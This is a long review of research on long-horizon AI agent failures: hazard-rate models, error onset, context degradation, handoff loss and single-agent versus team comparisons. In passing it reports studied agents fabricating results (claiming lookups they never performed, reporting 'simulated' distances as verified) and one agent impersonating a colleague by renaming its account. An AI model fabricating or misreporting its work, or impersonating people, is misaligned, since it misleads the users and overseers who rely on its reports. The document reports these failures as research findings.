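In early 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$, and rises if $k > 1$. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A $k$ of 0.6 would make the 80% horizon 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a similar $k$ to the other models despite the unusually wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons.

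A falling average doesn't show that the risk falls within any one task, as the example with two kinds of task illustrates. Zhao (2026) proves this for METR's curve in the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant hazard rates produces exactly the same curve, and so do some mixtures in which the risk rises during each task. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't show how the risk changes within a task.

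Repeated runs of the same task can provide the missing information. If a task of length $t$ has constant hazard rate $\lambda$, two independent runs both succeed with probability

$$e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda(2t)}$$

which is the chance of succeeding once on a similar task twice as long. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If the risk rises as a task goes on, the second half is more dangerous than the first, so two successes correspond to one success on a task less than twice as long. If the risk falls, they correspond to one on a task more than twice as long.

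When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling risk. Results for the five strongest models on the original suite pointed to a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. On the newer suite, results for nine of the ten strongest models also pointed to a rising risk in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times. The method also assumes that difficulty is distributed the same way among short and long tasks, which can't be confirmed from METR's data.

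The risk may also appear to rise because the agent lacks some ability that the failed tasks need, in which case errors building up over the run have little to do with the failures. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, two runs would succeed exactly as often as one, and the test would give its most extreme result. GPT-5's results partly fit this pattern. Zhao concludes that separating the two explanations requires testing the same task at several lengths.

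The low ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore good evidence against using one half-life to predict success across a varied set of tasks, but weak evidence about what happens during a run. The choice of curve also matters a lot in practice at high reliability. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull fit as under METR's type of curve, and neither curve fits the data clearly better.

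### Where errors enter a run

Researchers have gone through the records of runs step by step and compared them with the $p^L$ model. If an agent succeeds half the time and has the same risk of error at every step, half of its failures, a quarter of all runs, will have started by 42% of the way through. This figure comes from solving $2^{-x} = 0.75$, where $x$ is the fraction of the run completed and 0.75 is the share of runs still free of error.

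In practice, errors seem to start earlier than this. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by hand, totaling over 63,000 steps. The runs came from seven frontier models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Most came from epistemic errors, meaning mistakes in what the agent knew or assumed.

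In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. In each run, they looked for the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the median mistake came 18% of the way through. In 42% of all 95 runs, the mistake was a bad decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabrication, such as reporting a lookup that the agent had never performed.

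If the risk of a mistake were the same at every step, a median first mistake 18% of the way through failed runs would imply an agent that succeeds only about 2% of the time. But failed runs can also last longer, because a stuck agent keeps trying. In *AgentProcessBench* by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), failed runs on GAIA, a set of research questions, averaged 7.8 steps, against 4.0 for successful ones. Extra steps after the mistake make it appear earlier as a share of the run. Counting only the first mistake in a chain also favours early positions.

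When failures begin also depends on the task. Fan and colleagues gathered 1,000 runs by five models on two sets of questions and two sets of tool-use tasks, and had people label each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. Failures on the questions often came from an initial error in reasoning or format. On the tool-use tasks, they tended to come later, when an agent broke a rule it had to follow. A customer service agent, for example, may not have to apply the relevant rule until the end of the conversation.

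Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They measured length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so 50 failed attempts at a simple task would not make it count as long. Across more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models, failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate as tasks grew longer. The $p^L$ model cannot represent this change in the mix of mistakes.

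| Study | Runs examined | Who labelled the errors | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | 1,794 command-line coding runs | People | Failures begin in the first few steps |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 95 failed runs by teams | A language model | Median origin at 18% of the run |
| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 question-answering and tool-use runs | Two people per run | Early errors on questions, later ones in tool use |
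| Wang, Bai and colleagues | Over 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots | A language model, checked on 40 runs | Planning and memory failures dominate longer tasks |

The labels are reliable enough to support these broad patterns but not to locate an error exactly. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.767. The annotators could consult labels suggested by three language models, but they evidently didn't just copy them, since the final labels matched the suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked labels on 40 runs, a small sample for validating thousands. Kappa was 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between the humans and the model that labelled the rest.

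Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to label each run and do not report having human annotators check its labels. They did compare its choices with existing human labels of the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have saved the run. Claude's choice matched the human label exactly in 40 of 88 runs and was within one step of it in 52. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is natural, because a decisive mistake can follow from an earlier false assumption. The human labels also have problems. In 25 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter stopped the orchestrator and the harness supplied the final answer, yet the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of them.

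### What happens after the first error

An agent's history includes its earlier mistakes. The agent may use a wrong value from an earlier step and get another wrong value, even if it makes no new mistake. Past mistakes can also make new ones more likely, even in steps that don't use the wrong value. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models working on a synthetic task made more errors when their context already contained their own errors. A fresh context can remove this influence, but it has a drawback, which the next section discusses.

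In the strict $p^L$ model, errors that lead to further errors would not affect the success rate, because the first mistake has already ruined the run. They matter in practice because agents can sometimes recover, and recovery becomes harder as more of the work depends on the mistake.

Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents kept a wrong belief or value and used it again in 74 of 95 failed runs. The same paper describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, which would have been reasonable if the message had gone to the right person.

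Agents often have the information they need to notice a mistake. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. When an agent or tool flagged a problem, agents usually retried or made a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. These figures make agents look worse than they are, because the sample contains only failures and so excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed.

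Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, studied both successful and failed runs. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work through two sets of tool-use tasks, and a stronger model judged every step. About 84% of runs contained an error. The agent later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps and corrected all its errors in 14.2% of the runs that had any. On the customer service tasks, it did so in only 3.4% of such runs. These figures again rest only on a model's judgements, and larger models may do better. A run can also succeed despite some mistakes. In Fan and colleagues' data, harmful steps made up between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs, depending on the benchmark.

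A small change to the model allows for this. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any damage, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^L$$

If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.99$, repairing 18.7% of errors raises the success rate of a 100-step run from 37% to 44%, and repairing half raises it to 61%. These figures assume that repairs are independent, so they are too high if earlier errors make later ones harder to fix.

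Counting wrong steps can exaggerate how quickly errors accumulate. In Fan and colleagues' data, 62.6% of the steps in failed GAIA runs were harmful, against 12.4% in successful ones. They take such differences as a sign that failures come from an accumulation of local mistakes. But their annotators marked every step that depended on an error as harmful until the agent corrected the error, so one early mistake could account for most of the harmful steps in a run.

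### From a missing filter to a false report

In an invented example, a manager asks an agent whether sales rose in the second quarter. The company's orders table includes cancelled orders, which are marked in a status column. Completed orders came to €900,000 in the first quarter and €880,000 in the second, so sales fell by about 2%. Cancelled orders in those quarters came to €100,000 and €220,000. The agent doesn't filter them out, so it gets totals of €1,000,000 and €1,100,000, which it saves in a new table. The database returns no error because the query is valid.

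Next, the agent breaks the sales down by region by adapting its first query, so the new query lacks the filter too. The regional figures add up to €1,100,000, and the agent notes that the numbers reconcile. It calculates growth of 10%, draws a chart and looks for a reason. It finds an advertising campaign that started in April and writes that sales rose by 10% after the campaign. As a final check, it recalculates the growth from the saved table and gets 10% again.

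The report is consistent because all its figures share the same mistake. The agent might still find a payments table showing receipts of €880,000 for the second quarter. It should then recheck the first query, but it might instead decide that some customers are paying late. In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, a verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

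Returning an agent to an earlier point in its run may not correct an error. If an agent totaling sales forgot to filter out orders that don't count, it might remember the second time. But if its plan defines sales as the total of all orders, it will write the same query again. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. In the sales example, a useful check has to examine the orders themselves to determine which count as sales.

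## Why can splitting a task help or hurt?

Splitting a task can help because a subagent starts with a fresh context, without the orchestrator's earlier mistakes and irrelevant search results. It can also hurt, because the subagent lacks anything the orchestrator forgot to mention. Some researchers have proved that a single agent can always do at least as well as a team, and others have proved that a team's advantage grows with the length of the task. The proofs make different assumptions about how well a model uses a long context.

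### Why a message can't contain more than its source

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base their case against splitting on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent could read, and $M$ the messages that the members of a team pass on. The team produces $M$ from $C$, so $M$ is related to $Y$ only through $C$, and it follows that

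$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting or summarising a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

In the example of the three companies, $C$ is the three sets of accounts and $M$ is the three subagents' reports. If the report on company B leaves out the restructuring charge, even a perfect orchestrator can't recover it from the reports.

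Tran and Kiela extend the theorem from information to errors. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve from $X$ alone. Then $P_e(C) \leq P_e(M)$, because an agent with the full context $C$ could write the messages $M$ itself and apply the best method for answering from them. It would be right exactly as often as an agent using that method with only the messages, so its own best method must be at least as good.

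This holds only if the team has no information that the single agent lacks. If a subagent searches the web and finds a page that was never in the orchestrator's context, the fair comparison is with a single agent that has read the same page. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a related proof by Ao and colleagues that, without new information from outside, no network of agents can beat a central decision-maker who knows everything the agents know.

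The argument also assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. $P_e(C)$ is the error rate of the best possible reader, but a language model with 100,000 tokens in its context may overlook the one relevant footnote.

### When the reader is imperfect

Tran and Kiela represent imperfect reading by replacing $C$ with a degraded version $\tilde{C}_\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means that more of the useful information is inaccessible. The inequality still guarantees that the full context contains at least as much information as the messages, but it doesn't apply to the degraded context, because the team did not produce its messages from that version. A team whose members each read a short passage well could therefore beat a single agent that reads the whole text badly.

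To test this, they gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, questions that require linking four facts, with a reasoning budget of 1,000 tokens. They corrupted the context and compared a single agent with a team working in sequence. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with a mask symbol, the single agent did better. At 50% the two were about even, and at 70% the team did better. Replacing tokens with random ones showed the same pattern more clearly. But when they deleted tokens, the single agent was still slightly ahead at the heaviest level, and when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, it stayed ahead at every level.

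This modestly supports the theory. Both systems apparently worked from the same corrupted text, so a single agent that used it perfectly could still have matched the team. The reversal suggests that the actual single agent made worse use of the text that remained intact. But an agent's context is rarely 70% random tokens. It is more likely to fill up with irrelevant but readable text, and in the test closest to that, splitting the task didn't outperform using a single agent.

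### How much does a long context hurt?

Context degradation is the rise in a model's error rate as its context grows. Anchan and Sen cite a 2025 benchmark, NoLiMa, on which 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-context score when the input reached 32,000 tokens. They also cite tests of 18 models in which the decline varied a lot between tasks and models. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) links the decline to a limit on how much information a model's attention can carry across a long input. On this account, the error rate depends on the longest context that any one agent has to handle, which a team can shorten even if it reads more text in total.

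Long histories seem to hurt agents in ways that simple reading tests don't capture. A review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), describes work on web agents whose success rates fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context, but they failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops.

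*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models on three sets of search questions. As runs grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it, long before their context windows were full. Failed runs often ended in these ways even on questions that the same model usually got right.

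Long runs also tend to be the ones going badly, so length itself might matter little. To separate the two, Xia and colleagues measured the share of each run's steps that showed repeated failure or no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with a higher share were generally more likely to end this way. Longer runs were also more likely to end this way than shorter ones with a similar share. Telling the models to keep searching hardly helped. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, it lowered the share of GLM-4.7's runs that ended this way only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

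Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concludes the opposite, that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. Nine mostly older models worked through up to 32 dependent operations, such as updates to account balances, either with the full history or with a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one.

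However, shortening the history left the model with only a carried-over state and the most recent turns. The steeper decline may come from losing earlier turns that the model could have used. A history of 32 short operations is also not very long, so there was little context degradation for the shortening to relieve. Mittal's result is a good reason to avoid cutting an agent's context carelessly, but it is weak evidence that long contexts are harmless.

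### A model with both effects

Handoff loss is the accuracy lost because the next agent gets a summary instead of the full earlier work. Anchan and Sen's model, in a preprint from October 2026, sets this loss against context degradation. As in the $p^L$ model, a task is a chain of $L$ steps that must all succeed, and steps fail independently. But the probability of failure, $\varepsilon(c)$, now depends on the number of tokens $c$ in the context. The model uses the quantity

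$$g(c) = -\ln\big(1-\varepsilon(c)\big)$$

because the losses of separate steps can then be added up, and a task with total loss $G$ succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$. For small error rates, $g$ is almost the same as $\varepsilon$. In the simplest version it rises in a straight line, $g(c) = g_0 + \lambda c$.

Anchan and Sen's running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose the values below as plausible illustrations and did not measure them.

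| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | Length of the task statement | 1,000 tokens |
| $k$ | Tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| $s$ | Length of the summary passed to the next agent | 300 tokens |
| $g_0$ | Loss per step before any effect of context | 0.002 |
| $\lambda$ | Extra loss per step for each token in the context | 0.000005 |
| $h$ | Handoff loss | 0.02 |
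| $m$ | Number of consecutive steps each agent takes | to be chosen |

With these values, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions. If an agent works alone, its failure rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. A handoff loss of 0.02 multiplies the chance of success by $e^{-0.02}$, so each handoff reduces that chance by about 2% of its value.

Suppose first that a new agent takes over after every transaction. At step $t$, the lone agent has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in its context, while a fresh agent has $c_0 + s + k$. The difference in their losses is $\lambda(k(t-1) - s)$. Adding this up from the second step to the last, and subtracting $h$ for each of the $L-1$ handoffs, gives the advantage of splitting:

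$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right)$$

The lone agent's extra loss grows with the square of the task's length, because each step adds tokens that every later step has to cope with. The total handoff loss grows only in proportion to length. Splitting therefore loses on short tasks and wins on long ones, starting at the crossover depth

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k} \right\rfloor + 1$$

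where the brackets mean rounding down (and $L^*$ can't be less than 2, since a one-step task can't be split). With the ledger's values, the numerator is $2 \times 0.0215 = 0.043$ and the denominator is 0.002. Their ratio is 21.5, which puts the crossover at $L^* = 22$. A single agent is the better choice for anything shorter, and a chain of fresh agents from there on. If the handoff loss were 0.05, the crossover would move to 52.

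Changing agents after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent takes $m$ steps, the team pays the handoff loss less often but lets each context grow for longer. On a long task, the part of the loss per step that depends on $m$ is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda k m + h/m$, which is smallest at

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

or about 4.5 transactions per agent for the ledger. The following success rates come from putting the example's values into the model.

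| Transactions | One agent | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

With five transactions per agent, splitting already does better on a ledger of eight. The crossover at 22 is therefore specific to one way of splitting the task, and a poor split can make teams look worse than they need to.

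If $\lambda$ is zero, context length has no effect on errors, so handoffs can only hurt and one agent is best at any length. Tran and Kiela reach this conclusion by assuming no context degradation. Tang and colleagues also leave out context degradation in their proof that a team's advantage grows with length. According to Anchan and Sen, the team's advantage in that proof comes from giving every step to several agents at once, with no limit on the extra computation, so the result is really about repeated attempts.

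In a very long task, even a tiny loss at each handoff can make failure likely. However well the agents perform, a chain of $L$ steps with a handoff between each step and the next succeeds with probability at most $e^{-(L-1)h}$, where $h$ is the loss per handoff. For a million steps, a handoff loss of one in a million caps success at 37%. Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless completed a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, without an error. Each agent made one move and received the exact position of every disk, so almost nothing could be lost in a handoff. Their system also took a vote at every step.

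The model leaves out a lot. Real steps don't fail independently, and a longer chunk of work may need a longer summary, but the model gives every handoff the same penalty. A fresh context also doesn't prevent errors that a language model makes even when its context is short.

### The same test with two different results

Whether context degradation appears can depend on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen gave OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20b, 100 arithmetic word problems with six operations each and sampled two answers per problem. They put between zero and about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before each question. The prompt began with an instruction to finish with the answer on a line in a fixed format.

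| Tokens in context | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The arithmetic did not get measurably worse, although the data can't rule out a change of about four percentage points in either direction. But at the greatest length, the model left out the answer line in 51 of 200 responses. It had the right number in 47 of those 51, but a program that reads only the answer line would have rejected them.

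If only arithmetic errors count as failures, the test gives no sign that a fresh context would help. But if a missing answer line also counts, and the handoff loss is assumed to be 0.02, splitting after every step starts to help at 103 steps when each step adds 400 tokens, and at 20 steps when each adds 2,000. Anchan and Sen suspect that the instruction loses influence as it gets further from the question. If so, repeating it next to the question should fix much of the problem without splitting, but they did not test this.

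### Testing the prediction on real ledgers

Padding isn't much like an agent's history, where later steps depend on earlier ones, so Anchan and Sen also built the ledger task and ran the same model on it. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000 and mixes deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds, releases and reversals. A hold takes money out temporarily. A release returns it three to twelve steps later but identifies the hold only by its ID, so the agent has to look up the amount. A reversal undoes an earlier deposit or withdrawal in the same way.

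One system was a single agent with a growing history. The other started a fresh agent every five transactions, and the previous agent left it a note with the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems worked through the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. This is far worse than in the padding test, and length may not be the only reason. The history also contained the agent's own earlier mistakes, which can make new ones more likely, and this measurement can't separate the two effects.

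To measure handoff loss, Anchan and Sen had agents process twelve transactions and then do the next five twice, once with the full history and once starting from a note. Excluding fees, agents with the full history failed on 5.2% of steps, and agents with the standard note failed on 2.0%. Agents with the note did better because their context was much shorter. After correcting for context length, Anchan and Sen estimated a handoff loss of 0.036, but the 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss five times the estimate.

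The model used the error curve and the handoff loss to predict how often each system would succeed, and it predicted a crossover at 10 transactions when each agent handles five. A ledger counts as a success here if every step except the fees is right and every note passes on the balance unchanged. Fees are excluded because they depend on the current balance, so one early mistake would make nearly all the later fees wrong.

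| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Splitting scored higher at all three lengths. It also scored higher when only the final balance counted, with 64% correct against 49% at 20 transactions, 18% against 4% at 50, and 10% against 0% at 100, though most of the longer ledgers were still wrong even with splitting.

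The columns for the split system are the stronger test of the prediction, because it used no data from the split runs. The single agent's predictions rely on an error curve taken from the same runs they are compared with, so a close match there means less. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished.

The experiment included no ledgers near the predicted crossover, whose uncertainty range of 6 to 27 transactions includes the shortest ledgers tested. The results therefore support the claim that splitting works better on long ledgers, but provide little evidence about where the advantage begins. The experiment also covered only one small model, at its lowest reasoning setting, on one artificial task.

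Unequal token use could explain some of the result on shorter ledgers. Both systems had the same token limit per step, but the split system also wrote notes, and it generated about twice as many tokens in total on ledgers with 20 transactions. At 100 transactions the totals were nearly equal, and the split system still won. The single agent hit the limit in 5.1% of its calls, compared with 0.13% for the split system, but excluding the affected ledgers did not change which system won.

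A bigger reason for caution is that the note, together with the list of open holds, covers everything a later agent could need. It lists the last twelve transactions, and no reversal in the task reaches back further than that. Someone splitting an ordinary research or programming task usually won't know in advance what the next agent will need, so the handoff could lose much more information.

### Where to split

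Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, propose a way to find good places to split a task. They represent a run as a graph whose points are steps. An earlier step is linked to a later one if removing the earlier step from the history would make the later action noticeably worse. A bridge edge is a link whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected parts. Only that link carries information between the parts, so a subagent can do one of them if it receives, or returns, what the link carries.

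Suppose someone compares companies A, B and C by working out a margin from each company's accounts. Each link from a margin to the comparison is a bridge, because cutting it would separate that company's work from the comparison, so three subagents can do the work separately. But if the right way to treat B's restructuring charge depends on how A treats such charges, there is also a link from A's accounts to B's margin. Cutting the link from A's margin to the comparison would then leave A's work connected to the comparison through B, and cutting B's link would leave B's work connected through A. Only C's link is still a bridge, so one agent should handle A and B together, and another can handle C.

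Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting at a bridge never increases the total amount of earlier material that agents have to carry in context. The proof doesn't show that accuracy improves. It also assumes that the whole run is known in advance, whereas an orchestrator has to guess where the bridges will be. Their system, SAIGE, predicted bridges with an F1 score of 0.66 on a set of everyday tasks when using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. F1 combines the share of predicted bridges that were real with the share of real bridges that the system found, and a perfect score is 1. In their benchmarks, subagents helped more on separable tasks than on tightly connected ones, which broadly fits the theory.

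A wrong guess about how to split a task can leave agents stuck. In one reported case, agents had to compile the game Doom to run on a simulated MIPS processor. The correct compiler settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the system missed this link and separated the two parts. One agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem while another kept rebuilding the game and waiting for a version that worked, and neither had what it needed to get unstuck.

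Counting links is only a rough guide because it ignores how much each link carries. A single link might stand for one number or for a long document that no short summary can replace. In the ledger experiment, both the running balance and the amount of an earlier hold had to cross many of the boundaries, so neither link was a bridge. Splitting there still worked because the note carried both. Accuracy depends on whether the message contains everything the next agent needs, which is easier to ensure when there is only one link to carry.

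### Does it take a second agent?

In Anchan and Sen's model, splitting a task helps because it provides a fresh context. A single agent can also get one by finishing part of the task, writing a summary and clearing the details before it continues. This counts as a split in the model, with the same formulas and handoff loss. The same applies to tasks with several independent branches. If one agent works through $W$ branches of $L$ steps each without clearing its context, the extra loss grows with $(WL)^2$, but if it clears its context after each branch, the total grows only in proportion to $W$.

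Clearing an agent's whole context can remove details it still needs. *Spine* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that pauses an unfinished update to check whether the code compiles. *Spine* proposes marking the check as a subtask, replacing its details with the result once it is finished, and keeping the context of the unfinished update. Handing the check to a subagent would also keep those details out of the first agent's context, but it would add coordination work, which is hard to justify if the first agent just waits for the result.

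Xia and colleagues compared several of these methods on their search questions. In the plain loop, the agent kept its whole history. Other versions summarised the history when it became too long, or kept only the last three turns in full and summarised when necessary. In another, the main agent could call subagents that returned only summaries. The table gives the average accuracy across the three sets of questions.

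| Method | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarise when too long | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Keep the last three turns, with summaries | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Subagents | 64.9% | 57.5% |

All the methods beat the plain loop, and methods without subagents achieved most of the gain. Subagents worked best for Qwen3.5 but did worse than either kind of summarising for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3.5 being the more capable agent. That is plausible, because the main agent has to decide when to delegate and what to ask for, but two models are too few to establish it.

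On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 kept searching for longer when its context held fewer failed attempts, so the gains did not come only from reading the same material in a shorter context. It made about 22 tool calls per question in the plain loop, 47 when it kept only the last three turns, and 57 with subagents. The plain loop had the same limit of 100 turns, but the model usually stopped well before reaching it.

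## What do controlled comparisons of single agents and teams find?

In controlled comparisons, researchers give the same tasks, model and tools to a single agent and to a team. Teams have done much better on financial research and on everyday requests that divide into separate parts. Single agents have done much better on step-by-step planning, and have usually matched or beaten teams on programming and on questions whose steps depend on one another. Most other differences are only a few percentage points, and teams used more computing in some of the comparisons where they did better.

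### Gains on finance, losses on planning

The expanded 2026 version of Kim and colleagues' study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of the five arrangements described earlier. Most of the models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now at least a year old. Teams normally had three working agents, and every arrangement used the same tools and task instructions. The table gives success rates averaged over the models.

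| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (peer-to-peer) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4% (peer-to-peer) | about 56% (independent) |
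| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

All four kinds of team scored higher than the single agent on the finance benchmark and lower on PlanCraft. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change relative to the single agent's score was −0.3%.

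Kim and colleagues looked at the records of individual runs to explain the contrast. On a finance question about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and then followed one lead after another without covering enough of the topic. In the team, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations. None needed the others' results to begin, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

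In PlanCraft, a single agent making a diorite wall took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite into place and craft the wall. An orchestrated team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had real work to do. The team used much of its budget on messages.

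This explains the orchestrated team's score of 28.2% better than the independent agents' 17.0%, because independent agents don't send one another messages. Each independent agent also had fewer steps than a single agent, and the collector joined their outputs without choosing between them. Either could have lowered their score. Kim and colleagues picked these examples after they had the results, so the examples illustrate the explanation without testing it. Their complexity score for each benchmark doesn't help much to explain the results either, because Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) score nearly the same, and part of the score reflects how badly teams did.

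Kim and colleagues used 50 to 100 tasks on four of the benchmarks but only 20 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, because those are expensive to run. With 20 tasks, the 95% interval around one model's score extends about 20 points in each direction. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 fixed 65% of the bugs alone and 70% in a peer-to-peer team, a difference of one bug. Averaging over models removes some of this noise, but every model faced the same 20 tasks, so an unrepresentative selection would affect them all. The average difference of one point on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence, whereas the differences of 28 points on finance and 40 on planning are much too large to be due to chance.

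### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues state that single agents and teams had the same maximum number of steps in total and the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average. Other figures in the paper are hard to square with this. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, independent agents 11.4, peers 26.1, an orchestrated team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The paper's overheads of 58% to 515% are these extra turns:

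$$\frac{11.4 - 7.2}{7.2} \approx 58\%, \qquad \frac{44.3 - 7.2}{7.2} \approx 515\%$$

The experiment's settings also favour teams. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while an orchestrator's three subagents could take up to 45 in total, with three steps each in up to five rounds. The orchestrated team must also have used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, because their average success rates were almost the same but the single agent had 3.1 times as much success per 1,000 tokens. Perhaps the 4,800 tokens leave out the messages between agents.

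If the teams did use more computing, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, since they did worse even with the extra turns. Their gains on finance could be due to the extra turns rather than teamwork, because a single agent with four times as many turns might also have read more of the filings.

### What the 17-fold error figure measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and orchestrated teams 4.4-fold. The single agent fails about half the time, so a team can fail at most about twice as often. These figures therefore can't be comparisons of how many tasks teams and single agents fail.

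The paper has a separate measure for failed tasks. If $P$ is the share of tasks that a system completes, the task-level factor is

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3, but it varies with the benchmark. Calculated from the success rates above, it is 1.9 for independent agents on PlanCraft and 0.57 for the orchestrated team on finance, where the team failed less often than the single agent.

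The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the records of runs. They are meant to capture how much extra work results from coordination failures. This is an odd measure for independent agents, which don't coordinate at all. Independent agents have the highest factor, even though the paper's own classification of errors gives them a coordination failure rate of 0%. Each arrangement also has one value, which the analysis applies to every benchmark. The factors may come from the earlier, smaller study, because the single agent's success rate in the same list is 46.6%, which is its average over the four benchmarks with larger samples. Its average over all six is 45.5%.

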